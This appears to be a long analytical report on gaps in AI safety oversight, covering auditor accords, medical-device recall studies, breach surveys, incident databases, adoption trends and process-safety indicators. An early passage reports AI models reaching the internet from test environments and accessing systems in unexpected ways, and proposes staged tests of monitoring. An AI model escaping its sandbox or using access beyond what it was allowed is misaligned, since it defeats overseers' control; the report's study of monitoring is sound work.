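The checks that examine AI systems most closely tend to be the least independent. A bias auditor sees how a hiring tool treats each group but depends on the employer for the work. The researchers who grade AI developers are independent of them but see mainly what the developers publish. Government auditors have both access and independence, but GAO's audits of inventories examined agencies' records rather than whether their AI worked. The accord's auditors could see more than the researchers behind any index can, but the companies will choose them, pay them and write the standards.

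The accord also covers only some developers. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI signed it, but the other four companies in the AI Safety Index did not. Three of those four also did not answer the institute's survey, so they will remain among the developers outsiders know least about.

If all six companies meet the December deadline, outsiders will know that each has a team and an auditor, but they will need the audits for evidence that the controls work. One aim of the controls is to keep models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models did this after reaching the internet from test environments, and Meta and OpenAI have disclosed similar incidents.

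An auditor could test a company's monitoring by staging the behavior it is meant to detect and counting how many attempts it catches. If it caught 150 of 200 realistic attempts, the estimated detection rate would be 75%, with a sampling range of about 69% to 81%. The auditor could also record how long staff took to respond and how many of the company's models the monitoring covered. Repeating the test a year later would show whether the monitoring had kept up with more capable models.

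Under the accord, such results go to a committee of the company's board. A hospital or bank that buys the model would benefit only if the company also published them and disclosed what the auditor could examine and which faults remained. If the company published only a statement that the controls "operate effectively", the buyer would still be relying on the supplier's word, as most British financial firms already do.

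## Incident records and whether weak practice predicts harm

A gap in safety practice matters if unchecked AI does more harm than AI that someone has checked. The statistical evidence that it does is weak. Manufacturers more often recall medical AI that went on sale without a reported clinical study, but other differences between the devices may explain much of that. Studies of AI incidents at companies mostly lack a comparison group, and the number of incidents in public databases partly depends on how much people use AI and how much the press writes about it.

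### Recalls of medical devices

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI-enabled devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared for sale to the agency's recall records from November 2024. Nearly all AI-enabled devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, which does not require a prospective trial in people.

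Sixty of the devices (6.3%) had at least one recall, and together they had 182. Most of the recalls (109) were for diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices. The pattern is similar when counting each device only once, which prevents a few devices with many recalls from distorting the result. About 3.4% of devices had their first recall within a year of clearance, compared with about 1.6% a year over the next two years and 0.9% a year over the following two.

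Lee and colleagues then used the FDA's public summaries to sort the devices by whether the manufacturer had reported any clinical validation. After adjusting for the type of company, the medical specialty and whether clearance came before 2020, they found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation as for those with it (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

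A second study gives a less certain answer. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices up to August 2024. Their raw figures also show about three times as many recalls among devices without a clinical study:

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled | Share recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 | 2.6% |
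| None | 218 | 17 | 7.8% |
| No information | 180 | 13 | 7.2% |

The difference shrank once Ren and colleagues adjusted for other traits. For a typical radiology device that combines software and hardware, they estimated a 3.7% chance of recall within a year if it had a clinical study and 4.9% if it did not. The uncertainty ranges were wide and overlapped almost completely. They still concluded that missing study information was associated with more recalls, but they counted an 80% probability of higher risk as sufficient evidence, a lower threshold than medical studies generally use.

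### What else could explain the recalls

Hardware is one alternative explanation for the higher recall rate among untested devices, and Lee and colleagues did not adjust for it. Manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of the devices that combined software with hardware but only 2.1% of those that were software alone, perhaps because a physical device can also overheat, break or lose its connection. Suppose that testing had no effect on these rates, and that half of the untested devices included hardware but only one in twenty of the tested ones did. Manufacturers would then recall 7.1% of untested devices and 2.6% of tested ones, close to the real figures.

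Recalls also depend on how many people use a device, because a fault that nobody notices cannot lead to a recall. Lee and colleagues found that publicly listed companies made 53% of the devices in their study but accounted for 92% of the recalls. They suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. But listed companies probably also sell to more hospitals, which gives staff more chances to find a fault, and they may have larger complaints departments.

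Both studies relied on what manufacturers had made public, so some of the "untested" devices may have been tested. A company that omits its testing from a public summary may also be careless in other ways, and the missing study would then be a sign of the problem rather than its cause.

Ren and colleagues may also have adjusted for too much, because they controlled for whether users or manufacturers had already reported problems with a device. A fault that a clinical study would have caught may lead first to problem reports and then to a recall, so adjusting for the reports hides part of the effect of skipping the study. Their statistical method also shrinks weak associations towards zero. The true effect of testing could therefore be larger than their adjusted estimates.

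Recalls are an imperfect measure of harm. A manufacturer may recall a device before it hurts anyone, or fix a dangerous fault with a software update that it doesn't label a recall. Both studies also concern manufacturers' testing, whereas the hospital surveys cover hospitals' own checks. One result is still relevant to hospitals. Manufacturers had recalled 12 of the 31 devices with reported problems in how people used them (39%), compared with 3.6% of the rest. Ren and colleagues suggest that such problems can arise when a hospital uses a device in conditions its makers didn't plan for, which local evaluation could reveal. No published study appears to compare patient harm at hospitals that evaluate their AI with harm at hospitals that don't.

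### Data breaches and the missing comparison group

The most widely quoted figures on AI incidents at companies come from a yearly study of data breaches by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm. IBM, which sells security products, sponsors and analyzes the study. The latest edition covers 602 organizations that suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026 (IBM, *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled*, 2026). At 21% of them, a security incident involved an AI model or application (Emerging Europe, *Policy without control*, 2026). Of those, 92% lacked proper AI access controls, such as limits on who can use a model (IBM, *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge*, 2026). In the previous year's edition, 13% of organizations had such an incident, and 97% of those lacked proper controls (IBM, *13% Of Organizations Reported Breaches Of AI Models Or Applications*,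 2025).

We can't conclude from the 92% that missing controls cause AI breaches without knowing what share of unaffected organizations also lacked them. The next table has 1,000 invented companies that all use AI. In every column, 100 of them have an AI breach, and 92 of those lack access controls. The columns differ only in how many of the companies without a breach lack access controls.

| | 50% of unaffected companies lack controls | 92% lack them | 97% lack them |
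|---|---|---|---|
| Breach rate without controls | 17% | 10% | 9.5% |
| Breach rate with controls | 1.7% | 10% | 23% |

The same 92% is therefore consistent with controls cutting the risk by nine-tenths, doing nothing, or going along with more than twice the risk.

IBM's study also found that 40% of all 602 organizations used access controls on their AI models and data, which provides part of the missing comparison. If both questions measured the same thing, about 241 organizations had controls and 361 did not. About 10 of the 241 (4%) would then have had an AI incident, compared with 116 of the 361 (32%), a very strong association.

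The two questions probably did not measure the same thing, since "proper" controls is a stricter standard than any controls. An organization whose AI has just been attacked is also likely to decide that its controls were not proper. If only 20% of the 602 had controls that would pass the stricter test, the rates would be 8% with them and 24% without, and if only 8% had them, the rates would be equal. Asking every organization the same question about its controls before the breach would have shown which share is right.

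Even then, the comparison would cover only organizations that had suffered some kind of breach, which excludes any company whose controls kept every attacker out. Ponemon also chose its sample by judgment, and its researchers thought it leaned towards organizations with more mature security programs, as Emerging Europe notes.

The figures on policies have the same weakness. Of the 68% of organizations without an AI governance policy, about half were still developing one. To learn whether policies help, readers would need the rate of AI incidents among the 32% that had finished theirs. The study does compare costs. Breaches at organizations with tools for managing identities and access cost about $226,000 less than the average of $4.99 million. The difference is less than 5%, and the tools may not explain it, because better-run organizations may both buy such tools and contain breaches faster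 for other reasons.

EY's September 2026 poll of 202 large US companies asked about harm more directly. According to Neely, 36% had experienced an AI incident with material negative effects. But 98% of the companies had a policy, so only about four without one were available for comparison. EY's 2025 survey of 975 executives had too few organizations without losses, since EY reported that 99% had lost money because of AI risks, which leaves about ten that had not.

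EY's 2025 survey made one comparison between better and worse practice. Companies with defined principles for responsible AI reported 30% fewer risks than less prepared companies, according to a summary of the results. This may reflect a real benefit, since careful companies might be expected to notice more problems. But the same person reported both the principles and the risks, so the result may also reflect executives who describe everything about their company favorably.

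### How incident databases collect cases

Incident databases could in principle supply the missing information on harm, but the AI Incident Database depends on people submitting news reports. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that they submit only a very small fraction of the incidents the press covers, and that almost all the submitted reports come from English-language media.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a more automated system. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents (which caused harm), hazards (which could have caused harm) and unrelated events. The OECD does not independently verify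 the reports.

A case enters either database only if someone notices the harm, connects it with AI and tells a journalist who publishes the story. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice to a teenager may meet these conditions. A credit model that rejects slightly too many applicants from one group probably won't, because each applicant sees only their own rejection.

One event can also become several entries. The OECD's system adds articles to an event for four days, and later coverage is likely to appear as a separate event. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched the system for American cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matching entries for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, three individual cases remained.

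Well-known companies attract the most entries. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which links 1,901 incidents to companies' filings with the US securities regulator, found that OpenAI had more incidents than any company in the paper's sample except Alphabet, Google's parent. Both companies have huge numbers of users and constant press attention, so their incident counts are weak evidence of whose AI is safer.

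### Why counts rise when safety doesn't fall

Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count combines three things: how much people use AI, how often each use causes harm, and how likely anyone is to record the harm. In simple terms:

**recorded incidents = uses × harm per use × share of harms recorded**

If use triples, harm per use halves and the share of harm recorded doubles, the number of recorded incidents triples even though each use has become safer. They estimated that American users had about 4 million conversations with chatbots seeking support over self-harm in 2024, and that 2.4 million of these included a harmful response. For 2025, they estimated 4 million out of 12 million. Harmful responses rose by two-thirds because use tripled, while the share of conversations with one fell from 60% to 33%.

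These figures are rough because they apply OpenAI's data on ChatGPT to every chatbot. When Mengesha and colleagues allowed for the uncertainty, they estimated a 59% probability that use had grown while harm per use had fallen. The larger number of harmful responses is also a real increase in harm, whether or not harm per use fell.

In *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), Trout, Koyejo and colleagues tried a similar calculation for advanced AI as a whole. They combined news reports, lawsuits and AI companies' own records of misuse into an index of incidents, and user numbers, spending and computing volume into an index of use. Incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while use grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by more than 80%. The lead author works for a company that insures AI, and the calculation rests on only three years of data. The researchers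 also suspect that the press increasingly ignores routine AI failures, which would make the rate appear to fall even if nothing had improved. For OpenAI alone, records of misuse grew 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025 and messages grew 5.8-fold, so the rate fell by only about 12%.

For an organization, the simplest equivalent is incidents per system in use. A bank with 100 AI systems and ten incidents has a lower rate than one with ten systems and three incidents, even though it has more incidents. When some systems are used much more than others, incidents per 1,000 decisions would be a better measure, because a sepsis alert that screens every patient has far more chances to fail than a tool that staff open once a month.

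Dividing incident counts by use doesn't correct for how hard an organization looks for incidents. Suppose two hospitals each have 20 AI systems and 40 harmful errors a year. One reviews a sample of cases every week and finds 30 of the errors. The other waits for complaints and hears about five. The careful hospital reports 1.5 incidents per system and the careless one 0.25, so the careful hospital appears six times as dangerous. If its reviews also led staff to fix faults, and it then had only 20 errors and found 15 of them, it would still appear three times as dangerous.

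This detection bias could hide a benefit of good practice, and it makes incident counts a poor basis for rewards. A manager whose bonus depends on reporting few incidents can earn it by cancelling the weekly review. Comparing only serious harms, which are harder to miss, would reduce the bias but not remove it, because a patient's death from a missed diagnosis may never be traced to the software.

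### A study that could settle the question

Weak practice probably leads to some extra harm, because checks find faults that might otherwise go unnoticed and keep affecting people. Duke's reviewers, for example, found the misread drug doses. It is unknown how much harm a typical check prevents or which checks prevent the most.

A convincing study would need to record each system's safety practice before any harm occurred and look equally hard for harm in all of them. Organizations that cannot review all their AI at once could choose at random which of several similar systems to monitor first. Outside reviewers would then examine the same number of cases from each system, without knowing which ones the organization had been monitoring. The random choice would control for differences such as hardware and company size, and the outside review would control for detection bias.

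The study would have to be large. If 6% of unmonitored systems caused serious harm in a year and monitoring halved that, researchers would need about 750 systems in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need more if systems in the same organization tended to fail together. ASIC's review of 23 Australian firms covered 624 AI uses in total, so even a large bank could not run such a study alone. A regulator or a group of hospital systems could.

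A cheaper design would start with systems known to have caused harm and match each one with several similar systems that had not. Researchers would then compare the dated records of testing and monitoring from before the harm occurred. The matched systems would supply the comparison group that the breach study lacks, though the design would still miss any harm that nobody had noticed.

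## Whether the gap narrows over time

Adoption and safety practice are both rising in most repeated surveys. The share of all organizations that use AI without a given practice falls only if, among those using AI, the share without the practice shrinks by a larger factor than adoption grows. If adoption doubles, for example, the share of AI-using organizations without the practice must fall by more than half. Measuring this change also requires two surveys that ask similar questions of similar respondents, and few pairs of surveys come close to meeting that requirement.

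### Hospitals check more models and find more uses for them

The American Hospital Association asked American hospitals nearly the same questions about predictive AI in 2023 and 2024. Adoption rose from 66% to 71%, and the share of hospitals using it that had evaluated all or most of their models for bias rose from 44% to 57%. Of every 100 hospitals, about 37 used predictive AI without having evaluated most of their models for bias in 2023 (66 × 0.56), and about 31 did in 2024 (71 × 0.43). By this measure, the gap narrowed by about a sixth.

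A looser standard gives a less encouraging result:

| Hospitals per 100 that used predictive AI without reporting that they had evaluated | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All or most models for bias | 37 | 31 |
| All or most models for accuracy | 24 | 21 |
| Any model for bias | 18 | 18 |

The last row did not change because the share of users reporting any bias evaluation rose only from 73% to 74%, and growth in adoption offset that increase. Most of the progress therefore seems to have come from hospitals that went from checking some of their models to checking most of them.

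Some of the change could be due to different hospitals answering each year. Huang and colleagues analyzed 4,055 yearly responses from 2,562 hospitals, so about 1,490 hospitals answered in both years and 1,070 in only one. If the hospitals answering twice made up 70% of respondents in 2023 and 80% in 2024, and the share of them evaluating most of their models for bias stayed at half, the overall figure could rise from 44% to 57% only if the share was 30% among hospitals answering only in 2023 and 85% among those answering only in 2024. A difference that large is unlikely, so at least some hospitals probably improved.

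Differences in which hospitals responded may explain more of the rise in adoption. After adjusting for size, ownership, location and similar traits, Huang and colleagues found that hospitals were only 1.9 percentage points more likely to use the models in 2024. If adoption had risen by that much instead of five points, about 29% of hospitals would have lacked the bias evaluation in 2024, and the gap would have narrowed slightly more.

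The improvement was also uneven. The next table repeats the calculation for bias, using the "all or most" standard, for four types of hospital.

| Type of hospital | Per 100 in 2023 | Per 100 in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| In a multi-hospital system | 44 | 33 |
| Independent | 22 | 26 |
| Leading records vendor | 48 | 32 |
| Other records vendors | 28 | 28 |

Among independent hospitals, AI adoption rose from 31% to 37% while evaluation rose only from 30% to 31%, so their gap appears to have widened, though the increase is small enough to be due to chance. There is no sign that independent hospitals were catching up. The national improvement came from hospitals in large systems, where one decision at headquarters can change the answers of many hospitals.

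Such decisions can also make a trend look stronger than it is. Among for-profit hospitals that used predictive AI, the share with models they had built themselves fell from 83% to 43% in a single year. So many hospitals probably did not scrap their own software in that time. One or two chains may have answered the question differently, or not answered at all.

The number of hospitals that had not evaluated most of their models fell from 37 to 31 per 100, but hospitals using AI were, on average, using it for more purposes. The share using it for billing rose from 36% to 61%, and the share using it for scheduling rose from 51% to 67%. Of the six uses on the questionnaire, the average hospital using AI had about 3.3 in 2023 and 3.9 in 2024. If the hospitals that had not evaluated most of their models had the average number of uses, they accounted for about 123 uses per 100 hospitals in 2023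 and 118 in 2024. That is a fall of 5%, compared with 17% for the number of such hospitals.

Even this calculation may be too favorable. A hospital that had checked all ten of its models in 2023, then bought ten more and checked one of them, would have checked 11 of its 20 models. It would count as a success in both years, although the number of unchecked models had risen from zero to nine.

### The 2025 hospital survey does not extend the series

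In 2025, 57% of hospitals used predictive AI integrated with their records system, according to Richwine and colleagues. The drop from 71% in 2024 doesn't necessarily mean that hospitals stopped using it, because the AHA changed the question. It had previously asked about models in the records system or in an app launched from it. In 2025 it asked about integrated and non-integrated AI separately, so some hospitals may have counted those apps as non-integrated. Richwine and colleagues also counted "don't know" as not using AI, whereas the 71% leaves those answers out. When they combined integrated and non-integrated predictive AI, the figure was 69%.

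The change also affects the figures for generative AI. Richwine and colleagues conclude that adoption far exceeded hospitals' plans, but they compare the 77% for all generative AI with 2024 answers that covered only AI within the records system. In 2024, 32% of hospitals used generative AI within that system and another 25% planned to. The comparable figure for 2025 is 61%, only slightly above the 57% those plans implied. Adoption still nearly doubled in a year. Richwine and colleagues note that generative AI has spread faster than electronic records did between 2011 and 2014, when the federal government paid hospitals to adopt them.

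Bias evaluation would have had to spread very quickly to keep up with hospitals' adoption of generative AI. If 57% of the hospitals using generative AI in 2024 had evaluated most of it for bias, the same share as for predictive AI, about 14 in every 100 hospitals would have used it without that evaluation. At the same rate in 2025, the number would have risen to 26. Holding it at 14 would have required 77% of users to evaluate most of their generative tools, 20 points higher than the year before. Hospitals raised the equivalent figure for predictive AI by 13 points in a year, and they had been using those models for much longer.

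### British finance has more policies and more bought-in AI

Repeated surveys of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the FCA found that the share using AI rose from 58% in 2022 to 75% in 2024 and 86% in 2026. Part of that rise may come from differences in which firms volunteered each time.

The 2024 figures show how much the mix of respondents can affect measured adoption. Of the 118 firms that responded, 19 were insurers and 18 were international banks, and about 95% of these used AI, according to the Bank of England. Among the other 81 firms, the share works out at about 66%. If insurers and international banks had made up half of the respondents instead of 31%, overall adoption would have been 80%, even with no change in any firm's use of AI. A similar shift in the mix in 2026 could account for nearly half of the 11-point rise.

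Firms outside the survey may be quite different. The British government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* reports that in early 2025 only 21% of firms in finance and real estate used AI. The figure comes from a general business survey, which would include many small brokers and agents that are unlikely to answer a regulator's questionnaire on AI.

For governance, only one pair of questions is close enough to compare:

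| Question | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI framework, principles, guidelines or best practice | 82% of firms using AI | Not asked in this form |
| Firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards | Not asked in this form | 94% of firms completing the full survey |

If these measure the same thing, the share of firms using AI without any such document fell from about 14% (75 × 0.18) to about 5% (86 × 0.06). The 12-point rise in the share of AI-using firms with a document is slightly more than chance would normally produce in samples of this size. The 2026 figure is probably too high, because it covers only the 105 firms that completed the longer questionnaire. "Best practice" is easier to claim than a firm-wide standard, which makes the improvement more credible.

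The 2024 and 2026 figures on monitoring can't show whether monitoring declined, because they measure different things. In 2024, 88% of firms using AI named accuracy and related measures as metrics for monitoring how well their models worked. That question was about which metrics firms used, and a firm could name accuracy after testing a model once before launch. In 2026, only about half reported ongoing monitoring.

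The same problem affects the figures on how well firms understand their AI. In 2024, 34% claimed complete understanding of the AI they used and 46% claimed partial understanding. In 2026 the regulators asked separately about important systems that firms had built and ones they had bought, and 77% claimed deep knowledge of the former and 24% of the latter. Understanding therefore appears to have risen or fallen depending on which 2026 figure is compared with the 34%.

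The shift towards suppliers is easier to follow. According to DIGIT, third-party systems rose from 33% of all reported systems in 2024 to 39% in 2026, and from 35% to 53% of those that firms rated as highly important. In 2024, firms gave that rating to 16% of third-party systems and 16% of all systems, so a system's origin made almost no difference. By 2026, third-party systems were nearly twice as likely as in-house ones to be rated highly important.

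Buying a larger share of their important AI systems could reduce firms' overall knowledge of those systems, even if they learned as much about in-house and bought-in systems as before. As a rough illustration, suppose firms deeply understood 77% of their important in-house systems and 24% of their important bought-in ones in both years. The share of all important systems they deeply understood would have fallen from 58% to 49% because a larger share was bought in.

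Regulators' inspections cannot yet show whether the gap is narrowing, because no regulator has published a repeat inspection. APRA's 2026 review made many criticisms, but these do not show that Australian practice had deteriorated since ASIC's 2024 review, because the two reviews examined different things. ASIC looked at how firms of various sizes treated their customers, while APRA looked at the soundness of some of the largest institutions and gave almost no counts. The FCA's examples of good and poor practice have no earlier edition to compare them with.

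ASIC could start tracking the gap over time by returning to the same 23 firms to see how many had finished their planned improvements before their use of AI grew.

### Late adopters can make progress look like decline

The share of British businesses using AI doubled in a year, from 16% in the government's first survey, in early 2025, to 32% in its second, in early 2026. Both surveys aimed to represent businesses in general, so differences between their respondents are less of a concern than in the survey of financial firms. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade designed the second survey to revisit the topics of the first, and the second survey's report has sections on AI usage policies and human oversight. Because adoption doubled, the gap on either practice narrowed only if the share of AI users without it more than halved.

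That would be difficult when half of the users are new. Suppose that a country has 100 businesses, and that newcomers to AI are less likely to have a policy on it:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier adopters with a policy | 12 of 16 (75%) | 14 of 16 (88%) |
| New adopters with a policy | None yet | 5 of 16 (31%) |
| All adopters with a policy | 12 of 16 (75%) | 19 of 32 (59%) |
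| Businesses using AI without a policy | 4 | 13 |

A survey would show the share of AI-using businesses with a policy falling from 75% to 59%, although no business had dropped its policy and two of the earlier adopters had written one. The share would fall because newer adopters were less likely to have a policy. The decline would still matter to customers, since three times as many businesses would be using AI without a policy, but it would not show that businesses fail to learn from experience. Surveyors could separate the effect of new adopters from changes among existing users by asking each business when it started using AI.

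The effect must have been small among American hospitals, because about five in every 100 started using predictive AI between the two surveys. Even if none of those five had evaluated most of their models for bias, the 2024 rate among earlier adopters would have been 61%, compared with 57% among all users.

Limited evidence suggests that late adopters usually start behind earlier ones in safety practice, even though they can copy policies that others have written and buy products that others have tested. In the AAA-ICDR survey of large organizations, very few of those with limited AI deployment had a clear process for escalating problems, while most of those with extensive deployment did.

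In ISACA's poll of practitioners, the share of organizations with a comprehensive AI policy rose from 28% in 2025 to 38% in 2026. The share without one fell from 72% to 62%, so the gap would have narrowed as long as AI use among these organizations grew by less than 16% (72/62 = 1.16). This is plausible if most of them already used AI, as one expert commenting on the results suggests. The fall would not be enough to narrow the gap among businesses like those in the British survey, where AI use doubled.

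### The standard moves as the technology changes

A question can keep the same wording but become a weaker test of safety practice as AI use changes. Suppose a company wrote an AI policy in 2024, when its staff used chatbots to draft emails. The policy bans pasting in customers' data and requires staff to read each draft before sending it. In 2026 the company gives an AI agent access to its customer records and lets it send the emails itself. Nobody pastes anything or reads a draft, so neither rule applies. The company would still answer "yes" when asked whether it has an AI policy.

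In EY's September 2026 survey of large American companies, nearly all had a formal AI policy, but only about half of those with AI agents had updated their governance to cover the agents. Tracking the share of companies with a policy over time would therefore show the work as almost finished, while tracking the share whose governance covers their agents would show it as about half done.

The AI in British finance has changed just as much. In 2024, gradient boosting was the most common type of model, at 32% of uses. It combines many small decision trees to produce a prediction such as a credit score. Foundation models accounted for 17%. By 2026, generative AI made up 56% of reported systems. The categories are not identical, but most firms' AI is now clearly a different kind.

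Experience with predictive models only partly helps a firm check generative ones. A bank can check a model that predicts loan defaults by waiting to see which borrowers default. It has no equivalent record of whether an AI-generated summary of a customer's complaint was accurate, so someone has to compare the summary with the complaint. A firm that has validated credit models for ten years may therefore have little experience checking most of the systems it now uses.

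McKinsey's maturity scores are also hard to compare over time. Its 2026 survey assessed controls for agents alongside older aspects of governance, and organizations averaged 2.3 out of 4. If the average were still 2.3 in 2027, organizations might have made no progress, or they might have improved while the controls they needed became more demanding. McKinsey could make the comparison fair by publishing one score for the original controls and another for those added since.

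### Whether practice is catching up

The gap may be narrowing because organizations can reuse their early safety work. A hospital that evaluates its first model has to form a committee, get access to patient data and agree on a test, all of which it can use again for its second. Practice should therefore start slowly and then speed up, while adoption slows as fewer organizations remain to adopt AI. The fall from 37 to 31 among hospitals fits this account, as does the growth in policies in British finance, in ISACA's poll and among European insurers, where the share with a dedicated AI policy rose from a quarter in 2023 to 49%.

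All of these measures count organizations, however, which favors the optimistic case as adoption approaches its limit. In the British financial survey, 86% of firms already used AI, so adoption can grow by a factor of only 1.16. Once every firm uses AI, each additional firm that writes a policy will narrow the gap. But there is no similar limit on the number of systems each firm uses, so the organization-level gap could close completely while the number of uncovered systems continued to grow.

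The main support for the pessimistic case is the growing number of AI systems that firms run. In 2024, British financial firms expected their median number of AI uses to rise from nine to 21 within three years. A firm on that path would add 12 systems, requiring four launch reviews a year, which most firms could manage. But if it re-reviewed every live system annually, those re-reviews would rise from nine a year to 21. The work of re-review and monitoring grows with the total number of systems in use rather than the number added each year. This may help explain why nearly all the firms reported reviews before launch but only about half reported monitoring or periodic re-review.

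Other measures also suggest that the gap is widening. Firms are buying a growing share of their important systems from suppliers, and the use of generative AI within hospitals' records systems has nearly doubled. IBM's studies of organizations that had suffered data breaches fit the same pattern. Among those that had an AI-related incident, the share without proper access controls fell from 97% to 92% in a year. But such incidents became more common, so the share of all organizations studied that had both an incident and inadequate controls rose from about 13% to 19%. Increased use of AI could explain this rise without any decline in practice, but the gap still widens if use grows faster than practice improves.

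The cases for a narrowing gap and a widening one are probably both right, because they mostly describe different things. Organizations that have used AI for several years are getting better at writing policies and at checking their older predictive models. The evidence is fairly good for American hospitals and weaker for British finance. But the number of systems that nobody has properly checked is probably rising, because organizations are adding generative AI and agents faster than any survey has shown safety practice improving. This is less certain, since no published survey has counted both the AI systems in use and the ones reviewed, and later repeated the count.

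## Early signs that oversight is falling behind deployment

An organization can find out whether its own oversight is keeping up without waiting for a national survey. Refineries and chemical plants have a similar problem, because their worst accidents are too rare for a count of them to give warning. Industrial safety specialists have long paired leading indicators, which give early warning, with lagging ones, which record failures after the event.

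### A refinery with good injury figures

On 23 March 2005, a drum at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled with flammable liquid. The liquid shot out of a stack like a geyser and exploded (US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board [CSB], 2025). The CSB's official investigation, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), reported 15 deaths and 180 injuries.

The refinery's safety record had looked excellent. Before the explosion, its rate of recordable injuries was a third of the industry average (Hopkins 2009, *Thinking about process safety indicators*). In 2004 the rate improved so much that BP paid the whole workforce an extra bonus. Three people died at the site that year, but the injury rate excluded deaths.

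Injury rates mostly reflect falls, vehicle accidents and other hazards to individuals. They show little about process safety, which means keeping toxic and flammable substances inside the pipes and tanks. BP also counted leaks and other losses of containment at Texas City, which rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004, but nobody's pay depended on that count. Cost-cutting determined half of most workers' bonus, and safety, measured by injuries, determined a tenth.

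If a bank's managers track only the number of complaints about its chatbot, they may feel reassured while more and more of its credit models go a year without a check.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive observes in its guide *Developing process safety indicators* (HSG254, 2006) that failures discovered after a major incident often surprise senior managers who sincerely believed that the controls worked. Audits may not reveal these failures earlier, because they can be too infrequent to detect rapid change or may check only that the right systems exist.

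HSE's remedy is "dual assurance", which means setting a leading and a lagging indicator for each critical control. For a pressure alarm, a plant could track the share of alarm tests that staff complete on time and the number of alarms that fail when needed. If the tests are on schedule but alarms fail, the tests are probably poor. If the tests are late but no alarm has failed, the plant may just have been lucky.

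The American Petroleum Institute, an industry body, published a more detailed scheme, Recommended Practice 754, in 2010. Hopkins's *Safety Indicators for Offshore Drilling* describes its four tiers. The last column of this table suggests how an organization could apply them to AI.

| Tier | What a refinery counts | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leaks with serious consequences, or large ones (500 kg for flammable gas) | Errors that seriously harm someone or affect thousands of people |
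| 2 | Smaller leaks (50 kg for flammable gas) | Errors that reach patients or customers but do less harm |
| 3 | Challenges to a safety barrier that stop short of a tier 1 or 2 leak, such as a pressure relief valve opening | Errors that a reviewer or filter catches before anyone acts on them |
| 4 | The state of safety work, such as hazard evaluations completed on time | Overdue re-reviews, or launches without approval |

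### Which events are worth counting

Hopkins thinks the distinction between leading and lagging indicators matters little, partly because safety authorities use it inconsistently. An alarm that fails during a routine test is a leading indicator under HSE's formal definition, but HSE classes it as lagging in one of its own examples. Hopkins argues that an indicator should show how well the controls work, and that the events it counts must be common enough to give a meaningful rate. If a site's leaks rise from one to two from one year to the next, the increase may be chance, but a rise from 100 to 200 almost certainly means something has got worse.

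The right indicator depends on the size of the organization. A regulator that oversees thousands of hospitals may see enough serious AI errors to track them directly. A hospital with 20 AI systems might go years without anyone noticing a serious error, so it would learn more from the errors its reviewers catch or the number of overdue checks. Hopkins advises moving to these earlier events only as far as needed to find something that happens often enough to count.

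He prioritizes failures in use because they show that a control did not work. He writes that if China's coal mines carried out more safety audits and just as many miners died, nobody should conclude that safety had improved. The conference paper *Why a near miss is never a leading indicator* likewise argues that the industry undervalues lagging indicators.

This advice is harder to follow for AI. A detector can pick up a gas leak and an instrument can record a valve opening, but a wrong sentence in a discharge summary triggers no alarm. The number of known failures therefore depends on how hard people look, as with incident counts, so an organization that uses AI needs to measure its checking as well as its failures.

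### How a small increase can swamp a review team

A larger review team can be overwhelmed in the same way as the single reviewer whose delays quadrupled when requests rose from 8 to 9.5 a month. If the team can finish c = 20 cases a month and receives *a* cases a month, the average time to a decision is again 1/(c − a) months, and the average number of open cases is a/(c − a).

| Requests per month | Share of capacity used | Average time to a decision | Cases in hand |
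|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 80% | 0.25 months | 4 |
| 19 | 95% | 1 month | 19 |
| 19.8 | 99% | 5 months | 99 |

Requests rise by 24% from the first row to the last, and the delay grows twentyfold. A manager who tracked only completed reviews would see them rise from 16 to 19.8 a month and might conclude that the team was improving.

The formula assumes that requests arrive at random around a steady average, that some reviews take much longer than others, and that the team handles cases one at a time in order of arrival. If every review took the same time, the delay in the last row would be about 2.5 months. The delay would be longer if requests arrived in bursts, for example before the end of a financial year. The figures are long-run averages, which a busy queue approaches very slowly. A team that started with an empty queue and received 19.8 requests a month would have about 16 open cases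 after a year, compared with the long-run average of 99.

A team can also run out of time when the number of new systems holds steady. Suppose a company launches ten AI systems a month, each needing a 20-hour review, and re-reviews every system in use once a year, which takes ten hours. After m months it has 10m systems, so the monthly workload in hours is:

**200 + (10m × 10)/12**

| Months since the start | Systems in use | Launch reviews | Re-reviews | Total hours per month |
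|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 120 | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| 24 | 240 | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| 36 | 360 | 200 | 300 | 500 |

A team with 400 hours a month has no spare time left after 24 months, even though the company launches systems at a constant rate. The calculation assumes that the company starts with no AI systems, spreads re-reviews evenly over the year and retires nothing. The monthly workload would level off at 400 hours if the company retired each system after two years, or at 600 hours if it retired each one after four.

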